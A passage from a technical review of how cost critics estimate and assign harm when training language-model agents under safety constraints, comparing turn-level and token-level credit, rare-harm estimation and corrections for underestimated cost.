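The same paper gives a theoretical argument for turn-level credit, restated here in terms of harm. An agent writes a four-token response that ends the episode. The first token chooses between two file operations with equal probability. One operation leads to harm 55% of the time and the other 45%. The critic correctly predicts a 0.5 probability of harm before the response, but after the first token it predicts 0.35 for the more dangerous operation and 0.65 for the safer one, so each prediction is wrong by 0.2.

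With λ = 0.8 per token, the estimated cost advantage of the dangerous choice is

$$(0.35 - 0.5) + 0.8^3\,(0.55 - 0.35) \approx -0.048$$

when it should be +0.05. Training would make the more dangerous operation more likely. At the turn level, the TD errors inside the response add up with equal weight, so the wrong intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage comes out at exactly +0.05.

The correction at the end is even weaker in a longer response, and with 300 tokens and λ = 0.95 it is close to zero. But a token-level critic with λ = 1 inside the response would also cancel the errors, so the argument counts against letting credit decay within a response but doesn't settle whether the critic should make predictions there. It also assumes that the predictions at turn boundaries are exact. If the critic hasn't yet learned that the wrong path leads to a deletion, its prediction at the start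 of turn 4 will be wrong, and turn-level credit won't reflect the mistake.

### Do predictions change mainly between turns?

The paper also measured how its critic's predictions varied in eight batches of episodes from one training run of a search agent, totaling 2,048 episodes and 16,323 turns. It split the variation within each episode into differences between the turns' average predictions and differences among tokens of the same turn. Differences between turns accounted for more of the variation in 93.8% of episodes. This looks like good evidence that one estimate per turn is enough.

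However, as the previous section mentioned, turn boundaries held only 9.2% of the total squared change from one token to the next. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose a prediction rises by the same tiny amount at every token of the cleanup example, including when a tool replies. Variation between turns then makes up 99.75% of the total variation because later turns have higher values, but the 19 turn boundaries hold only 0.3% of the squared change. High variation between turns therefore doesn't establish that the critic's predictions jump when the tools reply.

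The 9.2% figure still suggests that boundaries matter more than other steps. If responses in the search run averaged 300 tokens, boundaries would make up about 0.3% of all steps, so a typical squared change there would be roughly 35 times as large as one inside a response. But most of the total movement would still happen while the agent was writing. Some of it may be useful, because the critic may detect a good or bad query as the agent writes it, and some may be noise. The measurements can't separate the two, and they come from a single run of a reward critic.

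How a cost critic should discount future harm probably depends on where the danger arises. It can arise within a response, as when the agent writes a wrong path, or at the boundary between turns, as when a tool returns a misleading message. A critic that makes one estimate per turn registers both, but only at the start of the next turn.

### What a turn-level critic loses inside a long response

Suppose the mistake in turn 3 of the cleanup example is at token 150 of 300, the critic is perfect and there is no discount. The exact cost advantage is then about 1 for the mistaken token and 0 for every other token in the response. Turn-level credit instead gives all 300 tokens an advantage of 1, so training discourages the script's comments and correct lines as strongly as the wrong path.

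These unfair penalties mostly average out. Harmless tokens that come before the mistake also appear in responses with correct paths, which have a slightly negative cost advantage. All continuations after the mistake get the same advantage, so on average training doesn't favor any of them. With a perfect turn-level critic, policy updates are therefore in the right direction on average, but noisier. The averaging is slow when the mistake occurs in only 1 episode in 500, and the noise grows with the length of the response.

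VETTA and MPO both try to recover some of the lost detail. They start from the turn's advantage and adjust it for each token:

$$A_{\text{token}} = A^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\,\big(A^{\text{local}} - \overline{A^{\text{local}}}\big)$$

Subtracting the response's average keeps the mean credit of the response equal to the turn-level advantage. The two methods define the local part differently. In VETTA, a second value head predicts at every token, and its advantages run to the end of the episode with γ = λ = 1. MPO has one head and adds up TD errors only to the end of the current response, with λ = 0.95 per token. With α = 1, the deletion would give these cost advantages at turn 3:

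| Credit | Token 50, harmless | Token 150, the mistake | Token 250, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Turn-level only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| VETTA | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| MPO | 0.94 | 1.93 | 0.93 |

MPO assigns the most blame to the mistake, but the harmless tokens still get about half as much. VETTA doesn't distinguish the mistake from the harmless tokens before it. With γ = λ = 1, every token in a response has the same observed outcome, which cancels when VETTA subtracts the average. This leaves the average prediction for the response minus the prediction just before each token. The paper therefore warns that this adjustment doesn't identify the effect of replacing a single token.

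An imperfect critic would change these numbers, and small errors between neighbouring tokens would degrade MPO more because it relies on local changes in the predictions. In the earlier tests of SCALE, the method with a separate success head, relying on a single local change reduced performance more than leaving out the success credit.

### How much the extra detail helped

MPO's ablation separates turn-level credit from the adjustment within turns. It used a four-billion-parameter model on three search benchmarks, with success rates in percent:

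| Version | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level PPO | 40.85 | 31.71 | 7.22 |
| MPO with turn-level credit only | 41.80 | 34.20 | 7.88 |
| Full MPO | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |

Moving to turn-level credit raised scores by 0.7 to 2.5 points, and adding credit within turns raised them by another 2.0 to 6.3. The first gain isn't due to credit alone, because MPO also uses one probability ratio per turn. Using a ratio per token instead lowered the full method's scores by 1.0 to 3.1 points. Full MPO also beat the strongest of the other methods on all nine of the paper's measures with both model sizes, by as little as 0.1 points. Each ablation had one training run, and the paper reports the best checkpoint of each run, which can make small differences look more reliable than they are.

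PPO and MPO trained their critics on the same targets, undiscounted observed returns, yet MPO's critic explained more of the variance late in training. Turn-level credit therefore can't have improved the targets. The paper suggests that MPO's steadier policy produced episodes whose outcomes were easier to predict. When cost critics are compared, a better fit may likewise reflect a change in the agent's behaviour rather than a better critic. Testing the critics on the same stored episodes would help to distinguish these explanations.

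VETTA's results also favour turn-level credit over plain token-level PPO. On a visual version of Sokoban with reward only at the end, token-level PPO solved 35% of the puzzles, Turn-PPO 78% and VETTA 85%. With extra rewards along the way, the rates were 29%, 79% and 81%. On ScienceWorld, they were 41%, 51% and 52%. The order wasn't the same everywhere. On WebShop with the seven-billion-parameter model, token-level PPO reached 74.8%, close to VETTA's 76.0%.

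The gap between token-level PPO and Turn-PPO on Sokoban is far larger in the VETTA paper than in Turn-PPO's own experiments. The set-ups differ, but the token-level baseline may also have had poor settings. The VETTA paper lists γ and λ only for VETTA. If the baseline used a λ of 0.95 per token, that could explain part of its weakness.

VETTA's ablation on WebShop suggests that the critic's training matters as much as the choice of credit. All versions used a 1.5-billion-parameter model:

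| Values the critic learned | Credit the policy used | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token only | Token | 44.8% |
| Turn only | Turn | 68.0% |
| Both | Token | 67.4% |
| Both | Turn | 59.8% |
| Both | Turn plus token, without subtracting the average | 55.0% |
| Both | Turn plus token, with the average subtracted | 72.8% |

Token credit improved by 23 points when the critic also learned turn values, even though the policy didn't use those values directly. Learning them may have given the shared network better internal features. The best version beat the turn-only version by 4.8 points on 500 test tasks. Random variation in the choice of tasks alone gives that difference a standard error of about 3 points, and variation between training runs would add to it. VETTA's error bars reflect repeated sampling from the same trained model, so they don't cover variation between training runs either.

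The benefit also depended on α, the strength of the token adjustment. When α rose from 1 to 3, success fell from 91.9% to 79.8% on ALFWorld but rose from 59.7% to 73.8% on WebShop. The paper used α = 3 for WebShop, 1 for ALFWorld and Sokoban, and 0.25 for ScienceWorld. With α = 1 on WebShop, VETTA would have done worse than the turn-only version in the table.

α would be much harder to tune for rare harm. If one setting led to a deletion in 1 episode in 500 and another in 1 in 1,000, a designer would need about 23,000 test episodes per setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

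## What do unpredictable tool outputs and rare harms do to the estimate?

Unpredictable tool outputs make the critic's training targets noisy, because the same command can leave the agent in a safe or a dangerous position depending on what the tool returns. Even a perfect critic has large TD errors then. Bootstrapping reduces the noise when many episodes pass through similar situations, but it adds bias while the later predictions are wrong. Rare harm is the harder problem, because most batches contain no example of it and a critic that always predicts zero has a very small error. The evidence on tool outputs concerns reward in language-model agents, and the experiments on sparse cost come from control tasks, so applying either to a cost critic for text is an inference.

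### How much of the noise comes from the tool

Suppose the agent tidying the project folder lists a configuration directory in half of all episodes and does something harmless in the other half. In 1 listing out of 50, the output contains a password for the live system that customers use. When the password is in its transcript, the agent goes on to damage the live system in 1 episode out of 5. Nothing else causes harm, and future harm is not discounted.

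The expected cost is then 0.002 before the agent chooses and 0.004 once it has written the listing command. When the reply arrives, the expected cost becomes either 0.2 or 0. For a token-level critic, this whole change occurs between the last token of the command and the first token of the agent's next response.

The law of total variance splits the noise in the TD target y between the agent's choice a and the environment's reply:

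$$\operatorname{Var}(y \mid s) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid s,a]\big)}_{\text{agent's sampling}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{environment's reply}}$$

When a whole turn is one step and the predictions for the next state are correct, the agent contributes 0.000004 to the variance and the tool contributes 0.000392, or 99% of the total. When each token is a step, all of the tool's noise occurs at the last token of the response.

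Pan and Schökopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, make the same split for a single episode. When the value function is correct, each TD error is the sum of the action's advantage, which they call skill, and a term for luck:

$$\delta_t = A_c(s_t,a_t) + \gamma B_t, \qquad B_t = V_c(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V_c(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

For the listing command, skill is 0.002, and luck is 0.196 if the credential appears and −0.004 if it doesn't. A Monte Carlo return includes the skill and luck of every remaining step, while a one-step TD target includes only those of the next step.

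### A large TD error can be correct

When the credential appears in the tool output, the estimate of future harm rises from 0.004 to 0.2, and both estimates are correct given the information available at the time. The TD error reflects the new information from the tool, so training should not eliminate it.

But a single reply is a poor target for the earlier prediction, because it gives either 0.2 or 0 when the correct value is 0.004. A lookup-table critic with a step size of 0.1 would raise its estimate from 0.004 to about 0.024 after one credential. Seventeen harmless listings would bring the estimate back below 0.004, and after 49 of them it would be close to zero. Smaller steps or larger batches average out this swing, but they also make the critic slower to adjust when the agent's behaviour changes.

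Clipping large TD errors would make the estimate stable but too low. If the code limited every error to 0.05, the prediction after the command would settle near 0.001, a quarter of the true value, because the limit would reduce only the errors from the rare dangerous reply.

The noise also affects the policy update. With one estimate per turn, the listing command gets a cost advantage of 0.198 when the credential appears and −0.002 otherwise. The average is the correct 0.002, but the standard deviation is 14 times as large. Averaging over about 780 listings would reduce the standard error to half the true advantage.

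A token-level critic can separate skill from luck in principle. Its prediction should reach 0.004 by the end of the command, so the command's earlier tokens receive only the 0.002 that the agent is responsible for. But a λ close to 1 still carries the luck back to those tokens. Pan and Schölkopf instead train a separate function for luck and subtract it. That function must average to zero over everything the environment might have done, so they also train a network that sorts transitions into a limited number of types. They tested this on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Modelling the range of outputs a shell command might print is much harder.

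### What bootstrapping gains, and the bias it adds

Right after the listing command, the Monte Carlo target is 1 in 0.4% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so its variance is about 0.0040. The TD target's variance is about 0.0008 if the next prediction is correct. Bootstrapping removes four-fifths of the variance because the critic already predicts a 20% chance of harm when there is a credential.

It has to learn that 20% from data. *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2023) illustrates the advantage of temporal difference (TD) learning over Monte Carlo estimation with an online shop that tests 100 versions of a web page, all leading to the same checkout. Monte Carlo estimates each version's sales from only that version's visitors. TD pools the visitors from all 100 versions to estimate how often people at the checkout buy, then multiplies that rate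 by the share of each version's visitors who click through to the checkout.

For lookup-table critics with plenty of data, they prove that the ratio of the two mean squared errors is

$$\frac{\text{MSE of TD at } s}{\text{MSE of Monte Carlo at } s} \;\to\; C(s)$$

where C(s) is an average, over the states that can follow s, of the share of visits to each that came through s. States count for more in this average if episodes often reach them from s and if much is still uncertain there. Suppose 100 different commands can each expose the credential and the agent uses them equally often. C is then about 0.2 for each command. With 1,000 episodes per command, the typical error in a command's estimated danger falls from about 50% of the true value to about 23%.

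In a simulated process with five states per layer and 120 steps, Cheikhi and Russo found that TD had about one-fifth of Monte Carlo's squared error for the value of a starting state. A policy update depends on differences between such values, and TD did up to 100 times better at estimating the difference between two starting states, because both estimates rely on the same later predictions, whose errors cancel.

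Pooling also biases the estimate. Suppose the agent finds a fifth of the credentials by deliberately searching for passwords and the rest by accident. It does harm 60% of the time after a deliberate search and 10% of the time after an accidental find. A critic that treats the two situations alike predicts 20% for both, which is a third of the true rate after a deliberate search and twice the true rate after an accidental find. More data won't correct this error.

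A second bias occurs early in training. If the critic still predicts 0.01 after a credential appears, the average target for the listing command is 0.0002 instead of 0.004.

Cheikhi and Russo point out that the gain disappears if the state records the entire history, because no two episodes then reach the same state. A transcript records the entire history, so a text critic can pool data across episodes only by generalising between similar transcripts. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance the gain from pooling against the bias.

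### Value jumps in search agents

The clearest evidence of such jumps in language-model agents concerns reward. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026) argues that an agent's chance of answering a question rises sharply after a successful search and drops after a failed one. GRPO nonetheless subtracts the same baseline, its group's average result, at every step of the episode.

They derive the price of a wrong baseline. Write g for the gradient of the log-probability of the chosen action, b* for the best baseline at a state and b for the one in use. The extra variance in the policy gradient is

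$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2 \mid s\big]\,(b-b^*)^2$$

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success at the start and a 10% chance after a failed search. After that failure, the return's mean squared distance from the baseline is 0.09 with the correct baseline of 0.1, 0.10 with no baseline, and 0.25 with a fixed baseline of 0.5, so a fixed baseline can be worse than none.

To measure the mismatch, Jiang and colleagues grouped states in which the environment had returned identical text, estimated the value of each group, and compared it with the value at the start. The squared gap could grow large as they allowed more turns. They treat b* as equal to the state's value, which holds only if the size of the gradient is roughly unrelated to the return. They also claim that the variance of returns can grow exponentially with the horizon. When the outcome is 0 or 1, the variance can never exceed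 0.25, but variance relative to a shrinking chance of success can grow that way.

In a search task, a fixed search engine over a fixed collection returns the same documents for the same query, so the variance split counts each jump entirely as an effect of the agent's choice of query. But a critic that hasn't learned what the collection contains can't predict the results any better than if they were random.

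Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), has no critic. It works as follows:

1. An embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters turns each step, meaning the transcript so far plus the action, into a point in space.
2. The method compares the points from current episodes with the points from successful ones, using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement that turns one set into the other.
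3. This calculation also yields a score for every step, which is higher for steps that resemble those of successful episodes.
4. Training adds the score to GRPO's advantage, with one-third of the total weight on the score.

The successful episodes come either from the current batch (online) or from a stored set of eight per question (offline). Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on question answering (at most 4 turns) and on TextCraft, a text game about crafting items (at most 30 turns). The table gives average scores in percent.

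| Task and model | PPO | GRPO | HPO online | HPO offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 3 billion parameters | 34.6 | 34.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 |
| Search, 7 billion parameters | 40.5 | 39.5 | 44.1 | 43.9 |
| TextCraft, 3 billion parameters | 76 | 81 | 84 | 86 |
| TextCraft, 7 billion parameters | 89 | 87 | 93 | 93 |

HPO also varied less between runs. Over three runs of the larger search model, the standard deviation was 0.3 points for offline HPO and 3.6 for GRPO. The scoring made each training step about 0.8% longer.

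These results are stronger evidence for step-level credit than against a fixed baseline. PPO learns a baseline for each state, so the variance argument predicts that it should beat GRPO, but the two scored about the same. The training curves fit the argument better, since GRPO collapsed suddenly while PPO improved more slowly and steadily. Jiang and colleagues report the best test score among each run's saved checkpoints, which hides any late collapse and inflates every method's score.

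A version of HPO for harm would probably have trouble with the credential, because the method forces steps with similar embeddings to have similar scores, and a directory listing with one extra line looks much like the same listing without it.

### Most batches contain no harm

If harm occurs in 1 episode in 500, a batch of 256 independent episodes contains no harm about 60% of the time. Episodes often aren't independent, because training usually makes several attempts at each task. Suppose 1 task in 50 is dangerous, the agent does harm in 10% of attempts at a dangerous task, and a batch holds eight attempts at each of 32 tasks. The overall rate is still 1 in 500, but 69% of batches contain no harm.

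When harm is rare, a low training loss is no evidence that the critic has learned anything. In the original cleanup example, with one Monte Carlo target per turn, a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.0018, while a perfect critic has an error of 0.0003. Both would look low on a plot, and at the start of an episode the two errors differ by only 0.000004. Measuring the error separately on the transcripts that follow a wrong path would reveal the difference, because the zero critic is off by 1 on every one of them.

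Harmless batches can also undo what the critic learned from a harmful one. Hundreds of harmless transcripts with target 0 can lower a neural network's prediction for a similar-looking dangerous transcript, so the critic tends to underestimate harm. A lookup table would keep its estimate for the wrong path until that path came up again.

The policy still gets a cost signal from batches with no observed harm. With λ = 1, each cost advantage in these batches is the negative of the critic's prediction. If the code rescales every batch's advantages to a fixed spread, it enlarges these small numbers until they affect the update as much as a real deletion would.

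Bootstrapping can help estimate the probability of rare events under the right conditions. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) reports that Monte Carlo often needs a number of episodes proportional to 1/u to estimate a small probability u with a given relative accuracy. The paper studies least-squares TD, which solves for all the values in a lookup table at once. In its examples, Monte Carlo's relative error grew exponentially with the number of states n, while Cheng and Weare proved that the relative variance of least-squares TD grows no faster than n³.

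The gain comes from breaking a rare event into common steps. Suppose harm requires ten steps in a row, each with about a 54% chance, so it happens in about 1 in 500 episodes. With 200 samples of each step, the estimate would typically be off by about 21%. Averaging finished episodes would take roughly 12,000 of them to reach the same accuracy. The deletion in the cleanup example doesn't break up this way, because it is rare only because of one unlikely choice at turn 3.

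Even when a harm can be broken into intermediate steps, the data must cover the late ones. Cheng and Weare's proof assumes that samples start from every state reasonably often. When they instead drew starting states at their natural frequencies, which is how often ordinary agent episodes visit them, TD's error also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually produced no estimate at all. To cover the late steps, a developer could start extra episodes from transcripts in which a credential has already appeared, but this changes the mix of training states and so brings back some of the risk of divergence. Cheng and Weare also expect ordinary step-by-step TD, which agent training uses, to converge very slowly on rare events.

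### Moving the cost to an earlier step

Another approach changes the cost signal before the critic sees it. Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, start from episodes that a monitor stopped at the first unsafe step. The only label is a cost of 1 at that step. They train a sequence model to predict an episode's total cost C from each partial episode, and they define the new cost of a step as the change in this prediction Ĉ:

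$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1}$$

The last step also receives the remainder, C − Ĉ_T, so the new costs always add up to the original total. With a perfect sequence model, the cleanup episode would have a cost of 0.002 at turn 1, 0.998 at turn 3 and nothing at turn 18. The critic would no longer need to pass the cost of the deletion back through fifteen turns.

The estimate would also stop predicting future harm. After turn 3, the new penalty has already been counted, so the correct prediction is zero even though the files are still about to disappear.

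Gelo and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks, simulated highway driving and a robot arm that must avoid a spherical hazard. Each data set had 5,000 stored episodes from policies trained without regard to safety. In the driving task, a step counted as unsafe when the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle. The researchers trained the same constrained method on the raw stop labels, on the output of a hazard classifier and on the redistributed costs, then ran 1,000 test episodes per policy.

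Redistribution cut violations roughly fivefold, although the paper doesn't name the baseline for that figure. On the driving task, the loss of reward relative to an unconstrained policy was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but with so few runs there could still be a real loss. The critic trained on raw labels predicted almost no harm except at the final unsafe position, even for cars already dangerously close to others. With redistribution, the predicted harm rose gradually as the car approached traffic. Redistribution also kept its advantage when the stop labels were shifted by up to 15 steps and when 20% of the safety labels were flipped.

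All of this depends on the sequence model assigning the cost to the right steps. The step costs add up to the right total however bad the model is, but a model that predicts zero throughout leaves the whole cost at the end. Gelo and colleagues note that the model learns statistical associations, not causes. If agents that write wrong paths also tend to list the folder first, the model assigns part of the cost to the listing. It also assigns cost for chance outcomes. When the credential appears, the model would assign 0.196 to a command whose real cost advantage is 0.002. The totals are also equal only without a discount. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, moving the deletion's cost from turn 18 to turn 3 raises its weight in the budget from 0.84 to 0.98.

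The test covered costs that were sparse within an episode but common across episodes, because the driving policies collided often. If only 1 in 500 episodes were harmful, a set of 5,000 would contain about ten harmful ones. The sequence model is trained with squared error, so it would be as likely as the critic to end up predicting zero.

### When several critics agree too closely

Some methods train several critics and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robots, with each critic predicting both reward and safety. It lowers the safety estimate in proportion to the critics' disagreement, then uses the correlation between the two predictions to avoid lowering the reward estimate more than necessary.

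In the main test, the safety signal combined staying upright with moving forward. The two-legged humanoid fell in 31 of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 912 for a baseline that handled reward and safety separately. On the one-legged hopper, falls dropped from 16 to 7.

Li, Zanger and colleagues then made the safety signal binary, with 1 for each step upright and 0 for a fall, and moved forward speed into the reward. COP-Q was no longer safer than the independent baseline, and its training became particularly unstable on the hopper and the humanoid. They attribute this to critics that hardly differ in their safety predictions, which makes the estimated covariance matrix nearly singular. If the critics' spread is 100 times smaller for safety than for reward, a 1% error in the matrix can become an error of up to 100% in the correction. Sparsity may not be the only cause, because the ablation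 also moved forward speed from the safety signal to the reward. Falls were also far more common than 1 episode in 500.

The same thing could easily happen to a group of cost critics for a language-model agent. After several batches without a deletion, they could all predict almost zero cost after a wrong path, and their agreement would look like confidence that the path is safe.

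## Do cost critics tend to underestimate harm?

In control tasks, cost critics often underestimate harm, even when harm is common. Training moves the policy towards actions with a low estimated cost, which are disproportionately those whose cost the critic has underestimated. Taking the higher of two estimates, or an upper bound over several, reduces the bias, but too much correction makes the agent needlessly cautious. Nobody appears to have measured the bias in a language-model agent. The same mechanism should operate there in a weaker form, but this is an inference.

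### Choosing the lower of two estimates

Suppose an agent has two possible actions, each with a true expected cost of 0.10. The critic's estimate for each action is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, so each estimate is right on average. The two errors are independent.

Now suppose training picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 0.15 only if both errors point upwards, which happens a quarter of the time. Otherwise it is 0.05. The expected estimate for the chosen action is

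$$0.25 \times 0.15 + 0.75 \times 0.05 = 0.075$$

but its true cost is still 0.10. More options make the gap wider. With ten such actions, the lowest estimate is almost always 0.05. The choice can also be a worse one. If the second action really costs 0.12, the expected estimate for the chosen action is 0.08, while its true cost averages 0.105.

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the same effect for rewards in 1993. Picking the highest reward estimate makes values too high, which inflated Q-learning's estimates in the Atari runs. Choosing between the two actions adds bias only if the critic's errors for them differ.

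Bootstrapping then passes the shortfall to earlier states. The target for the preceding turn uses 0.075 instead of 0.10. Suppose each earlier turn also offers two actions that lead to the same next state, with new errors of ±0.05. The expected estimate then falls by another 0.025 at each earlier turn. It is 0 four choices before the end and −0.275 fifteen choices before the end, although the true value is 0.10 throughout. A sigmoid output would prevent negative estimates, but the estimates could still be close to zero. Targets made from observed outcomes would average 0.10 at every turn.

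### The policy update can do the selecting

In this example, the target takes the lower estimate. Many methods instead train a separate policy, and the critic only estimates the cost of that policy's actions. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) proves that these methods can still have the bias, for reward critics and policies that always take the same action in a given state. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies that proof to cost with the signs reversed.

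Let Q̂ be the critic's estimate and Q the true cost. Compare two small updates of equal size from the same starting policy. One lowers Q̂ as fast as possible and gives the policy π̂. The other lowers Q as fast as possible and gives π. Then, on average over states,

$$\hat Q(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \hat Q(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\pi) \;\le\; Q(\hat\pi)$$

The outer inequalities hold because each policy is the better of the two by the measure used to produce it. The middle one is an assumption that the critic doesn't overestimate the cost of π to begin with. Together they imply that the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy that training produces. The proof doesn't give the size of the error. Fujimoto and colleagues note that the error may be minimal in any one update but can grow over many.

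Constrained training selects actions by reward minus μ times cost, so the weight μ affects how strong the bias is. Suppose the two actions have equal true rewards, and the reward estimates are also off by 0.05 either way. When μ is 0, the cost estimate has no selection bias because the choice ignores cost. The expected underestimate of cost is 0.0125 when μ is between 0 and 1, and the full 0.025 when μ is above 1. Since μ rises while the agent exceeds its cost budget, the critic may underestimate harm most when the agent is causing too much of it.

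### A budget makes the level matter

With a budget of 0.08, an agent whose true cost is 0.10 is over the limit, but an estimate of 0.075 puts it under. A method that sets μ from the critic's estimates would then lower μ when it should raise it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with reward critics, which can be far off and still improve the policy if they rank actions correctly, because their estimates aren't compared with a fixed threshold.

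*Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* by Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describes a method, DRCORL, that depends even more directly on the level of the cost estimate. Each update compares the estimate with the budget. When the estimate is well below the budget, the update optimizes only reward. When it is well above, the update only reduces cost, and in between it combines the two. If the critic's estimate is too low, training can therefore ignore cost entirely.

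This contrast with reward is slightly overstated. Designs that set μ from observed cost, as Safe RLHF does, don't need the critic to estimate the level of cost correctly. In constrained training, a reward critic also has to do more than put the actions in the right order, because doubling every difference between actions has the same effect as halving μ.

### What the control experiments measured

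Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a cost critic and an adjustable penalty on cost to soft actor-critic, a method that learns from stored steps. To find the true cost, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted cost. The critic severely underestimated it on both example tasks, and the agent often broke its constraint. They attribute the underestimation to the selection effect and to the larger estimation errors that come with old data.

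Old data can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found the same bias in two methods that collect fresh episodes for each update. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far an update can move the policy, and PID Lagrangian sets μ from how far cost exceeds its limit, the running total of that excess, and its rate of change. In several environments, both critics' estimates were consistently and significantly below the true values, which were calculated by averaging over 1,000 episodes.

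Both papers plot the size of the bias without stating it in numbers. Neither isolates the selection effect, so part of the shortfall could have other causes, such as critics that start near zero and learn slowly. Freezing the policy to test for lag would only partly separate the causes, because it would also remove the selection effect. It is unclear how much Gao and colleagues' critics bootstrapped. The paper defines the critic by a TD update, but its pseudocode computes cost returns from the episodes, and it doesn't specify which of the two the network was trained to match.

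### Adding cost near remembered harm

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, raises the cost estimates near places where the agent has already done harm:

1. It stores the states in which the previous policy incurred a cost.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an extra cost, which is higher the closer they are.
3. It adds this extra cost, times a factor β, to the real cost in the critic's target and in the policy's cost advantage.
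4. It raises β when the critic's estimates are below the observed discounted cost and lowers β when they are above it.

MICE was tested on four navigation tasks, in which a simulated robot avoids hazards or stays inside a boundary, and on four tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit. Each method had six training runs of ten million steps and a cost limit of 25. With MICE, the bias moved close to zero and violations fell significantly, while reward was similar to or better than the comparison methods'. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within the cost limit throughout training.

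Raising every estimate by the same amount didn't work as well. When Gao and colleagues replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant doesn't distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, so this result fits the earlier point that uneven errors do the most damage.

A version of this memory for text would miss the early steps that lead to delayed harm. In the cleanup example, it would hold transcripts from the deletion but not from the mistake fifteen turns earlier. Gao and colleagues suggest storing states with a high expected future cost instead. But if the critic estimated that cost, the memory would leave out states whose danger the critic underestimates.

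MICE's correction is also designed to fade. Its formula multiplies β by γⁿ at the nth update, and when γ = 0.99, γⁿ falls below 0.01 after about 460 updates. The convergence proof relies on this decay, but an agent that discovers a new kind of harm late in training would get little help from the correction.

### Why the minimum of two critics is the wrong way round

A common way to reduce inflated reward estimates is to train two critics and use the lower prediction in the target. Fujimoto and colleagues introduced this technique in TD3, a method for controlling simulated robots. They accept that the lower prediction may be too low, because a policy avoids actions that look bad and so doesn't spread the error.

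For cost, the selection effect already makes the estimate too low, and the minimum lowers it further. Return to the two actions with a true cost of 0.10, and let one critic choose the action while a second has errors of the same size. The expected estimate for the chosen action depends on which prediction training uses and on how independent the critics are:

| Prediction used | Independent critics | Critics with identical errors |
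|---|---|---|
| The critic that chose | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| The other critic | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| The lower of the two | 0.0625 | 0.075 |
| The higher of the two | 0.1125 | 0.075 |

For a cost critic, the equivalent of TD3's fix is therefore to use the higher of the two predictions. A developer who builds the cost critic by copying the code of a reward critic that has this fix would use the lower one by mistake.

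Real critics fall between the two columns because they usually learn from the same data. Gao and colleagues used the higher of two cost critics' estimates with PID Lagrangian on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the networks. A target network works even less well as the second critic. Fujimoto and colleagues found that it made little difference, because the policy changes slowly and the target network stays too similar to the critic.

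### Upper confidence bounds over several critics

With more than two critics, training can use their average plus a margin for disagreement. Wu and colleagues train E cost critics on the same data from different starting weights and compute

$$\hat Q_c^{\text{UCB}} = \text{mean}_i\,\hat Q_c^{\,i} + k \cdot \text{std}_i\,\hat Q_c^{\,i}$$

where UCB stands for upper confidence bound and k sets the degree of caution. Suppose four critics predict 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 and 0.14. Their mean is 0.08 and their standard deviation is 0.045, so the bound is 0.102 with k = 0.5 and 0.169 with k = 2. The policy then avoids actions whose cost is uncertain as well as those whose cost is high.

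The full method, CAL, uses four critics on speed-limited running tasks and six on navigation tasks, mostly with k = 0.5. It also adds a quadratic penalty that immediately raises the effective weight on harm when the bound exceeds the budget and lowers it when the bound is below. This keeps the policy from oscillating, so the agent collects more data around one way of behaving. The critics' estimates there become more similar, the margin shrinks, and the agent can use more of its budget.

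Without the margin (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and on two of the navigation tasks the agent never learned to stay within its limit. Increasing k generally reduced cost, but setting it too high also limited reward. The number of critics mattered less, though adding more generally lowered cost, mostly on the harder task.

A cautious agent can still perform well. Wu and colleagues also ran CAL for four weeks on an advertising platform, where the bidding policy could change only once a week. It had to maximise what advertisers paid while meeting each one's target return. In the last two weeks, CAL brought in more than twice the payments of any other method and missed the target for 17% to 18% of advertisers, compared with 19.5% to 23% for the others. The test included no version of CAL without the margin, so it doesn't measure how much the margin contributed.

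The bound helps only if the critics disagree where they are wrong. Wu and colleagues found that the bound overestimated cost early in training on a running task, but not on a navigation task with sparse costs. The margin also almost disappears if harm is so rare that every critic predicts nearly zero. For a language model, several full critics would also require a lot of compute. Several value heads on one backbone would require little extra compute, but their errors would probably be more alike.

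### What overestimated cost does

Suppose that deleting temporary files raises the cleanup agent's expected reward by 0.02 and has a true cost of 0.002. With μ = 1, the action is worth taking. But if the critic estimates the cost at 0.05, the agent learns not to delete the files.

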